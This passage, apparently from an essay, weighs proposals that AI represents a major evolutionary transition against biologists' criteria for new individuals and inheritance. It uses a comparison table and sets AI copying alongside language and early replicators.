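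His best evidence is that people now depend on machines to survive. A nuclear explosion in space could destroy most electronic equipment across the United States. He argues that this would not have been a catastrophe in 1924, when only half of American homes had electricity, but that today it would cut off water, food and transport and cause mass death. But depending on machines to survive is different from reproducing as a unit. New York could not support its current population without machines, yet its people still have children separately from one another and from their machines.

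Antikythera also presents transitions as becoming more frequent, because better learners are better at producing the next transition. This trend depends heavily on which changes count as major transitions. If farming, cities and electricity each count, comparable changes in the ecology of bacteria should too, and most of those would be billions of years old.

### The biologists' criteria

Biologists' own standards provide a stricter test of these proposals. The table below applies the two standards for new individuals that Mills and colleagues describe, and then the standard for inheritance, which Rainey kept separate in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023).

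| Proposal | Do formerly independent units become unable to reproduce alone? | Is there a new population with heritable differences in success? | Is there a new way to store or pass on information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolvable AI under breeders | No | Partly, since people decide which variants to copy | Yes, because copying a model copies what it has learned |
| Evolvable AI in an open ecosystem | No | Yes, if the copies vary and compete | Yes |
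| Rainey: AI that persists without reproducing | No | No | Partly, since updated systems keep earlier improvements |
| Rainey: AI that reproduces and joins humans | Only if neither could later reproduce without the other | Yes, if partners stay together across generations | Yes |
| Rainey: AI that families inherit | Only if people could no longer have children without it | Yes, if children's systems resemble their parents' | Yes |
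| Agüera y Arcas: symbiosis of people and machines | No | None so far | Yes |

Of the criteria for a major transition, existing AI best meets the one about changes in how information is transmitted. Language lets people describe a skill, but each learner still has to acquire it, whereas a trained network can be copied in minutes with its skills intact. That might be enough to make AI a candidate for the 1995 list, which included language. West and colleagues would reject it for the same reason they reject human societies.

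Evolvable AI in an open ecosystem would create new individuals without joining old ones together. It would therefore resemble the origin of the first replicators, which Szathmáry does not count as a transition, and the name Müller and colleagues suggest for it, "Life 2.0", suits such an event. Rainey's contagious tumours may be an even closer comparison, because humans would have produced the new replicators.
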